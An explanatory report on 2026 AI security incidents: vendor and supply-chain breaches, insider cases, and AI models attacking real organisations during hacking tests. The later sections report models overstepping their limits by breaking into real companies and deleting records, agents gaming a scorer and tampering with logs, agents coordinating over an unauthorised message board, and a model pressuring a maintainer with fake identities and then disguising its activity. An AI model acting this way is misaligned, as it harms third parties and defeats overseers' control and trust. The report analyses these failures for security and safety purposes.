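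Even if the group had good intentions, others who might have used the same route may not have. David Lindner, the security officer quoted earlier, said a leak "was bound to happen". He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. No public evidence supports this, and the forum had a member on the inside, which an outside attacker would first have to arrange. That is not far-fetched, though. Anthropic warns investors that people might seek jobs at the company under a false identity to reach confidential data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

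### Why is a lack of evidence of harm not very reassuring?

Anthropic's finding about its own systems suggests that the group had not moved from the vendor's environment into the company's, where it might have looked for weights or for unfixed flaws in other people's software. But the worry about Mythos Preview was always that someone would use it to attack third parties. The group could have asked the model for an exploit from within the vendor's environment, copied the answer and used it months later from another computer, without leaving any sign of an intrusion in Anthropic's own systems.

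The finding was also early. Anthropic gave it to CBS News a day after the article appeared, and qualified it with "so far".

How much comfort to take from an empty search depends on how likely the search was to find something. Let *h* be the probability, before anyone looks, that the group misused the model, and let *d* be the chance that investigators would find signs of misuse if it had happened. Assume they never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the probability of misuse becomes:

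*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 20%. If a search that would catch misuse 90% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2%. If the search would catch misuse only 30% of the time, the probability falls to about 15%, and the investigators would have learned little.

For the April access, *d* depends on the records. If Anthropic kept every request and answer and could tell which came from the group, it could read them and settle most of the matter. If the vendor kept poor records, or the group's requests were mixed in with the contractor's real work, investigators could easily miss something. Anthropic did not make clear in its 22 April statement which case was closer to the truth.

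Anthropic also had reasons to describe the incident narrowly. It was suing the Pentagon for designating it a supply-chain risk, and The Next Web thought the outsiders' access would complicate its argument in court that it rigorously controls its most capable models. Anthropic's statement may still be true, but this is a reason to want someone outside the company to check it.

### Has Anthropic published the results?

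As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published any outcome of its investigation, more than seven months after the investigation began. It has written about other security problems in that time. In August, after its models had reached real computer systems during tests, it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and said it was planning an independent review of those incidents with METR.

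In October, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). CBS News reports that the company warns in it of unauthorised access to information about its models by insiders or by outsiders such as nation-states. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month to improve its protections, including those against the theft of model weights. There is no public sign that the April access prompted the delay.

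Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold some of what it found. Details of how the group gained access could help others do the same, and naming the contractor could expose an employee to retaliation. Anthropic could still say when the group lost access, whether investigators had a full record of the group's requests, and whether the claim about other unreleased models was true.

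## How do suppliers, shared software and insiders expose unreleased work?

The group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview reportedly worked out the model's location from information leaked in a breach at Mercor, a startup that supplies AI developers with training data. Mercor was a victim of criminals who tampered with free software that thousands of companies use. AI developers can lose secrets through a supplier or shared software even if nobody breaks into their own systems. They can also lose secrets to their own employees, who may already have access to them.

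### What do data firms know?

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, but they also need examples and corrections from specialists. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature, and that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Hiring such a firm is easier than directly recruiting hundreds of doctors for a project that may last a few weeks.

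To do this work, the firm has to know a lot about the developer's plans. Suppose a developer wants its next model to find mistakes in loan agreements. The data firm might hold the test agreements, the rules for grading the model's answers, the project's code name and the identities of the lawyers who grade them. A rival who read the rules would learn which skill the developer is working on and what it counts as a good answer. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) argues that a competitor can copy a dataset more easily than the method behind it.

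Criminals may be more interested in the lawyers, because an attacker who had their names, identity documents and work history could impersonate one of them or choose someone to bribe.

According to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human*, Mercor does not tell its contractors whose model they are training. That limits what one contractor can reveal, but Mercor presumably has to know which customer each project is for. It works for several competing developers, so a single breach can expose all of them.

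### How did the attack reach Mercor?

Mercor was several steps away from the first company the attackers compromised. Researchers attribute most of the chain to a criminal group called TeamPCP:

1. An intruder obtained credentials belonging to Aqua, which makes a security scanner called Trivy. Aqua began replacing them after disclosing the problem on 1 March, but not all at the same moment. The intruder may have used one that still worked to steal the new ones.
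2. On 19 March the attackers used their access to tamper with Trivy.
3. LiteLLM, a free software library that lets a program switch between different companies' AI models, used Trivy in its automated security checks. The attackers apparently stole a token there that let them publish new versions of LiteLLM.
4. On 24 March they uploaded two tampered versions to PyPI, the main public store of software for the Python programming language. These collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them.
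5. Mercor was one of the companies affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, later claimed to have its data.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) credits Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, with raising the alarm after tampered LiteLLM packages caused havoc on his computer.

Many reports put the exposure at about 40 minutes, a figure from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and the first user report came after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is more believable because PyPI hosted the packages and counted more than 119,000 downloads of the tampered versions. At LiteLLM's usual rate, which PyPI puts at about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 installations of all versions combined.

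Download counts can overstate the number of victims, since one company's automated systems may install the same package many times a day. The Australian Federal Police estimate that TeamPCP hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials in its whole campaign.

Nobody has publicly explained how LiteLLM connects to Lapsus$. Researchers at the security firm Wiz say TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$, so TeamPCP may have passed Mercor's stolen credentials to the gang. Mercor has not confirmed this.

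### What did Mercor lose?

Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. It said it had moved quickly to contain the incident and hired outside investigators. It did not answer Fortune's specific questions about Lapsus$'s claims.

Lapsus$ said it had up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. The samples are some evidence of a theft, but they do not show how much was taken. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor had not validated the four-terabyte figure, although The Next Web presents it as Mercor's finding.

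The Next Web also gives a breakdown, which it attributes to court filings and the hackers: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. If that is right, nearly three-quarters of the data concerned job applicants. The total is therefore a poor measure of what AI developers lost, since a complete set of grading rules might take up less space than one minute of video.

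Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. OpenAI continued its current projects but began checking whether the breach had exposed its training data. Meta's pause could protect only material it had not yet sent to Mercor.

Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April. HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions in one California federal court that month, and PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) cites a count of at least seven by 23 April. The plaintiffs in one case say the breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Other plaintiffs mention facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. The screenshots could also matter to AI developers because they might show the tasks contractors were working on.

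Mercor says it strongly disputes the "speculative claims" in these cases. Some plaintiffs also blame its suppliers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a suit against Mercor, LiteLLM and another vendor, Delve.

In August, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. Police estimate that at least 300 gigabytes of data were stolen in the whole campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). Lapsus$ claimed to have taken far more from Mercor alone. Both figures could be true, because police were still examining seized data and Lapsus$ may have carried out a separate theft. By early December, none of the lawsuits appears to have led to a ruling or settlement. How much the thieves learned about developers' training methods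 is still not publicly known.

### Why did LiteLLM fail twice?

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after March. It isolated parts of the process from each other and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lasting publishing tokens with ones that soon expire, so a thief has much less time to use a stolen token.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October. In March they had bypassed its release system and uploaded their versions directly, but this time, LiteLLM (2026) admits, the system itself built, signed and published the malicious version. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to submit and approve the malicious code.

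A digital signature normally gives users some assurance that a file came from the publisher and has not been changed since. In October it offered no protection, because the publisher's own system had signed the malicious file. The attack also affected LiteLLM's Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software. Customers who used the official image in March had been safe because it used fixed, older versions of its components.

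LiteLLM contained the second attack within a day and published an account of it two days later. But the company could not prevent that attack, even though it had suffered a major one seven months earlier and had good reason to take security seriously.

AI developers also publish shared software. In May 2026, researchers at the security firm Aikido found a malicious version of the Python package for connecting to models from the French developer Mistral AI. According to LiteLLM's notice, this was part of a wider attack that also hit more than 170 JavaScript packages. The malicious code endangered Mistral's customers, but it is not evidence that anyone reached Mistral's unreleased models.

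A service supplier can expose a developer more directly, as in the October intrusion into Anthropic's business systems. Late that month, a security startup called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. It is unclear whether Cathedral was describing the same intrusion. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contacts and basic account records, which does not rule out access to the Slack messages. Cathedral may have exaggerated, since hacking Anthropic would be good advertising for its business.

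### Should developers wait before they update?

A company can protect itself from many of these attacks by waiting before it installs new versions of software. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the newest version. It recommends that developers specify the exact version they use and wait a few days before accepting a new one. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious versions released in March and October, because LiteLLM or PyPI removed them within a day.

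But waiting also delays security fixes, which uses up part of the head start. PyPI suggests exempting security updates from the wait, which is probably the best compromise, though an attacker could still try to disguise malicious code as an urgent fix.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

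Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi national, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* gives their account of what happened:

- He placed the recorder around 28 September, in a room he had no permission to enter.
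- He used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms, executives' locations and meetings with outside partners.
- On 5 October he returned and checked behind the television. Security staff found a second recorder that day in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

Prosecutors have yet to prove these allegations in court. His lawyer denies any foreign plot, and authorities have not publicly established that a foreign government was involved or received any recordings. However, according to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture.

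OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) also reports that OpenAI claimed he planned to put recorders in other parts of the building. File restrictions would have done little to stop such eavesdropping, because executives may discuss an unreleased model's abilities or a secret deal long before anyone writes them down.

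OpenAI found the device about two days after it was allegedly installed. Insiders can go unnoticed for much longer when they copy files they already have permission to read. HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies* reports that prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of uploading more than 500 confidential files to his own account from May 2022 to May 2023. Google noticed only when he transferred more files from China, apparently near the end of 2023. ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology while working with Chinese* adds that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at work. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

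### Who could read OpenAI's code?

Several former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters, in an investigation carried by NDTV, that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They said some staff came to think management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

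OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository. The five people said that anyone with access to it could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The size and complexity of the code may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three of the five said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often modified.

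OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain model weights. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states.

The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI could have guarded its weights carefully while leaving the methods for making them open to too many people. The employees are anonymous, and some may have a grievance, but two intrusions support their main worry. In 2023 an outsider took details about GPT-4 from Slack channels that, according to OpenAI, were open to the whole company. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the monorepo.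 OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

Wide access for employees therefore also helps outsiders, because an intruder who takes over an employee's account can usually read whatever that employee can.

### Least privilege

The standard remedy, least privilege, extends the limits that Underhill recommended for outside workers to every employee and program. In a developer's research department, this would mean separate permissions for each project, a named person who approves requests, and a record of who opened what.

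A simple calculation illustrates the benefit. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker takes over any given employee's account in a year, and let *n* be the number of accounts that can open a project. If the takeovers are independent, the chance that at least one of those accounts falls is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each employee with access to the project independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 86% with 2,000 employees and about 4% with 40. Limiting access helps less against a skilled attacker, who would identify the 40 and target them.

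Programs also need limits on their access. A scanner like Trivy has to read code but does not need to publish it. If LiteLLM had kept its publishing token where the scanner could not reach it, the attackers would have needed another way in. Internal AI tools that search company documents for employees need similar limits. If such a tool can read more than the employee using it can, the employee can use it to get around other access restrictions.

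Least privilege slows research because researchers often can't predict what they will need. Someone trying to find out why a training run failed may have to look at another team's code, and may not know which team's until they look. If each request takes a day to approve, a search that used to take an afternoon could take a week. Researchers may also repeat experiments because they can't see that colleagues have already done them. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, both to attract staff and because it can lead to new ideas.

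Competition makes it harder for developers to accept security measures that slow their work. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This is probably too pessimistic, because a developer could leave ordinary code open to all its engineers and strictly limit access to weights, training methods and plans for unreleased models. OpenAI says it already does something like this. Deciding what to restrict is hard, particularly because an experiment that looks minor can turn out to be a breakthrough.

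### How do the three routes compare?

Attacks through suppliers, software and insiders differ in how quickly someone is likely to notice them and in how much the developer can do.

| Route | What it can expose | How soon someone noticed | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Task designs, grading rules, project names, contractors' identities | Mercor confirmed its breach about a week after the LiteLLM attack | Share less, have old material deleted, pause the work |
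| Shared software | Passwords and keys, and whatever they unlock | PyPI got its first report after 79 minutes | Fix versions, wait before updating, replace stolen keys |
| Insider | Files the person can open, conversations they can record | About two days for the recorder, about a year and a half for Ding | Limit and log access, check meeting rooms |

These times come from only a few cases and exclude people who were never caught. It still makes sense that malicious packages are caught sooner than insiders, because thousands of users install the same package and any one of them can report it, as McMahon did. Only the employer's security team may be looking for an employee who quietly copies files.

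A developer has less control over suppliers than over shared software or insiders. It can search its own records after an insider case and replace its keys after a software attack, but after a breach at a data supplier, the developer may have to rely on the supplier's investigators to find out what was lost.

Finding a theft quickly helps most when the thief has taken keys, because the developer can revoke them, though it has to revoke them all at once, as Aqua learned in March. The developer can't take back a stolen grading rule or recorded conversation, so it has to decide beforehand how many people and companies need access to such material.

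## What went wrong where unreleased models were being tested?

Between January and July 2026, AI models attacked the computers of real organisations during tests run by developers or their partners. The testers had permission to use the models, with no theft or borrowed logins involved, and had deliberately switched off many of the safeguards.

### Why do developers test models for hacking ability?

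A developer must know what a model can do before it can decide how strong the model's safeguards should be or whether to restrict its release. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common test, the capture-the-flag exercise. The tester invents a scenario and hides secret information, the flag, on another machine in a private network. The model has to break in and retrieve it. Developers turn off the filters for dangerous requests during the test, because blocking the attack would hide the ability they want to measure.

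Anthropic also uses outside firms, which offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone and an independent view of its models. One is Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) says it used to be called Pattern Labs. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical job as thousands of simulations or more, with results due in 48 to 72 hours. People can read only a small part of what the models do in that time.

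A model in such a test is told to attack and has no filters to stop it, so the tester relies on isolation from the internet to protect everyone else. If the network is open by mistake, the only protection left is any restraint the model learned in training. Isolation also makes a test less realistic. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so an isolated test may understate how much a model could help them.

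### One testing firm and four developers

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into real systems during Irregular's tests. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's test machines had a live connection. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says neither company knew about the connection until July.

In one scenario that Irregular has explained in detail, the model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked whether any real companies or websites used it, but missed a little-known internet domain. They gave the models the internal addresses of the simulated company, and most runs stayed there. In a few, the models went to the real domain instead and got into its production database. Irregular says such incidents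 occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

In four runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in this way. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In a September reassessment, Anthropic said the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July post had not mentioned.

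In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware, which limited the damage. But one of these companies leaked credentials when it ran the package, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database.

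An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Irregular says the whole issue came from "a single evaluation scenario". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents arose in three different fictional scenarios. All three scenarios had an open internet connection, and the same firm built the tests.

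The other developers have published less. OpenAI (2026) says its model entered a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target, found credentials, and used them to operate the site. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Meta's model hacked one company and Google's Gemini hacked three. Adding these figures would probably count some victims twice, because Irregular says several customers' models were involved in the incident with the matching domain.

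### Who knew, and when?

Anthropic began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had breached Hugging Face. On 23 July Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and started searching the records of 141,006 test runs. It had found three incidents by the next day. Two of the affected organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed anything, and it had not yet managed to reach the third.

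| Developer | When it learned of the problem | When it told the public | What its models had entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Found it on 23–24 July and told Irregular on 27 July | 30 July, with a further incident in September | Three organisations, then others in the September disclosure |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August | One real website |
| Meta | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August | One company |
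| Google | Late July, according to Irregular | 18 September | Three companies |

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's statement that it told the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic says that in its case, it notified Irregular. Google disclosed its incidents about seven weeks after Anthropic, and only when The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Because the news came out in stages, the incidents looked to the public for weeks like separate failures at separate companies.

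Constantin dates the incidents to May, which is right for Google. Anthropic's July post dated its earliest cases to April, but Anthropic had missed some transcripts that also showed internet access. While collecting material for METR's review, it found an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched more widely, through about 481 million transcripts, and found nothing else as serious. Some of Irregular's tests therefore had an open internet connection about six months before anyone noticed.

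### What happened at Hugging Face?

The breach of Hugging Face came from a test that OpenAI ran in its own research environment, which it had tried to close off from the internet. No outside testing firm was involved. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to obtain a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

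OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but the agents found a way to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says about 1,200 agents used this unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Agents used it to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days, according to the full METR report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026).

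The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but it did not yet know whose system it was. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said afterwards that he had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated (Palmer, *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*, 2026). OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

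OpenAI had already missed several chances to stop its agents:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board, as well as internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber tests started again on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

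OpenAI says the leaders handling the July problem did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. But the staff who advised on 27 June knew that agents were using an internal service to communicate.

### What did OpenAI and METR conclude?

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to cheat on the test. Greenblatt says that within four hours they found a cheat that worked on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

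According to OpenAI, most of these agents already had the right flag but broke into another company because they had read online that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so breaking in did not raise their scores.

OpenAI identified four kinds of behaviour that contributed:

- reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend;
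- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible;
- communication that OpenAI had not authorised;
- a readiness to adopt goals from other agents.

The unsolved tasks seem to have mattered a great deal, since they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. One agent paused because attacking Hugging Face seemed outside its instructions, then carried on when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, told it on the board that it could proceed.

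OpenAI also blamed its own safeguards. It already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors knowing what the agents had done.

METR's investigation gives some independent support to this account. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions from the report, except where noted. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. Six days is a short time to study the work of 1,200 agents. The investigators also looked at the agents'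 behaviour, so OpenAI's account of its staff's decisions is supported mostly by the company's own statements.

### What happened when the UK tested models with open internet access?

AISI gave models internet access in late July so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. By then Mythos 5 was available to approved partners and GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, but AISI tested both without their cyber filters. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in total.

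AISI found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These percentages are only a rough guide because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

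In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

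AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute disclosed it on 4 August and accepted part of the blame. It had told the agents which networks to attack and named some systems that were out of bounds, but had given them no rules for using the internet. Nobody was monitoring the runs live for this kind of behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible within its limits. But agents sometimes went beyond those limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

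EDRM warns against confusing this sort of behaviour with a sandbox escape. AISI's agents did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet, and they did not attack the institute's own systems.

On 23 October, Anthropic published a review of Mythos 5's conduct in these runs. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". The model persisted even after Anthropic told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to act this way.

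In September, Anthropic said that during the Irregular incidents, Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. Mythos 5 did both in AISI's tests, which the September assessment did not cover.

### Did the supplier fail?

The three cases differ in who was responsible for the test and in how the models got online.

| | Irregular's tests | Hugging Face | AISI's July runs |
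|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | An outside firm, for the developers | OpenAI | A government institute |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Restricted, but agents got through | Open on purpose |
| Who noticed first | Anthropic | Hugging Face | AISI |
| Most serious result | User data taken and records deleted at a real company | Credentials and private code taken | A failed attempt to plant malicious code |

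Constantin argues that four developers separately losing control of their models would be evidence about the models' abilities, while one badly configured test environment is evidence about supplier management. Irregular takes a similar view, saying the incident was not a sandbox escape or a sophisticated attack, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

The supplier explanation fits the Irregular incidents well because it accounts for four competitors having the same problem in the same few months. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The models also used simple methods, so the isolation did not have to withstand an exceptional attack.

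The developers were responsible too. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access without making sure this was true. It says either company could have checked the connection before the tests, watched them live or read the records more carefully. Anthropic also did not tell the models which systems they could attack. It says it is making changes as if it were solely responsible, which is sensible because only the developer can decide whether a firm gets the model.

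Poor supplier management was a much smaller factor in the other two cases. In one, OpenAI built and ran the environment from which its agents reached Hugging Face, although the agents got out by exploiting flaws in another company's software. In the other, AISI knew its internet connection was open.

### Or did the models fail to stop?

The simplest evidence against the models is that Opus 4.7, in all four runs, recognised in its written reasoning that the target was a real company and continued the attack. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the company was reachable and the name matched. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but the model had not tried to find out whether it had permission.

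Mythos 5 is harder to interpret because it kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. In July Anthropic accepted this as the model's belief and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September it had changed its mind. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Several experiments led to this change:

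- Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run, one at a time. They judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model's reasoning had clearly said so about only 1% of its actions.
- Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed itself to publishing the malicious package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them, much the same as before.
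- When Anthropic added a line plainly stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.
- A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step. If it came three steps earlier, it worked only 40% of the time.

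These results suggest that Mythos 5's mistaken belief that the internet was a simulation was only part of the problem. If that belief had been the only cause of the attacks, strong evidence that the internet was real should have made the model attack less. Anthropic describes the two faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

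The experiments have limits. Replays with edited evidence may not match what would have happened, Anthropic relied heavily on other models to classify the results, and it was investigating its own product. But a developer gains little by making its model look worse than it first said, and Anthropic knew that METR would see the transcripts, so the September assessment deserves more trust than the July one.

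In most of the later replays from the same work, the research model that had stopped by itself continued its attack, so it may have stopped partly by luck the first time. This weakens a sign that Anthropic had found somewhat encouraging in July.

Irregular argues that its incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because most frontier models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. That is a fair point about ability, but models in similar conditions have differed in whether they stopped when they should. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in AISI's tests far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of OpenAI's agents found the message board, described the attack as unethical and refused to take part.

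The testers had instructed the models to attack, told them that nothing outside was real and filled the exercise with realistic details. A human contestant might also attack the wrong website under those conditions. This is a good defence of the models' first contact with a real system, but a weaker one of what followed. Mythos 5 spent hundreds of steps trying to open an account, and looked for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a person would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just a test.

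### Why can both explanations be true?

Real organisations were harmed because two separate protections failed. Irregular's network was not closed, and the models did not stop at the first sign of a real company. Either protection would have prevented the harm, though Mythos 5's behaviour would still have been worrying and the open connection would still have been an embarrassing mistake. By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming both a failure of operational security and the behaviour of its models.

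Closing the network was the easier remedy for Irregular's tests, because a tester can check whether a machine has internet access before every run, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will respect the limits of its task. The explanation that focuses on the supplier is therefore more useful for preventing another such accident.

The Hugging Face case shows why better isolation may not be enough for stronger models. OpenAI had tried to close the network, but its agents broke through, partly because they kept trying to complete their tasks. Similarly, Irregular says that existing safeguards, properly used, could prevent most incidents like its own today, but perhaps not as models become more capable.

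Developers also can't rely on their own checks to identify which models are safe to send to a testing firm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of this behaviour in earlier models, but its pre-release checks did not show that Mythos 5 would go so far. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave conflicting signs about whether it was a simulation and had no intended solution within its limits.

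## What security rules apply, and do they reach vendors?

AI developers write most of their own security rules. The main laws in California and the European Union build on those rules by requiring developers to describe how they manage risk. A rule that covers only a developer's own servers would do little to secure a vendor environment like the one through which outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview, or test machines like those Irregular left connected to the internet.

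### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. The report defines five security levels (SL), each based on the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
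| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the model is a top priority for them |

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to Irregular's summary of the report.

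SL5 is extremely demanding. The attackers it addresses have expertise years ahead of anything publicly known, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for data centres. A developer that met the standard "could plausibly thwart" such attackers, but would be far from guaranteed to do so. Geoffrey Irving has said that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, which suggests that none of them is at SL5 yet.

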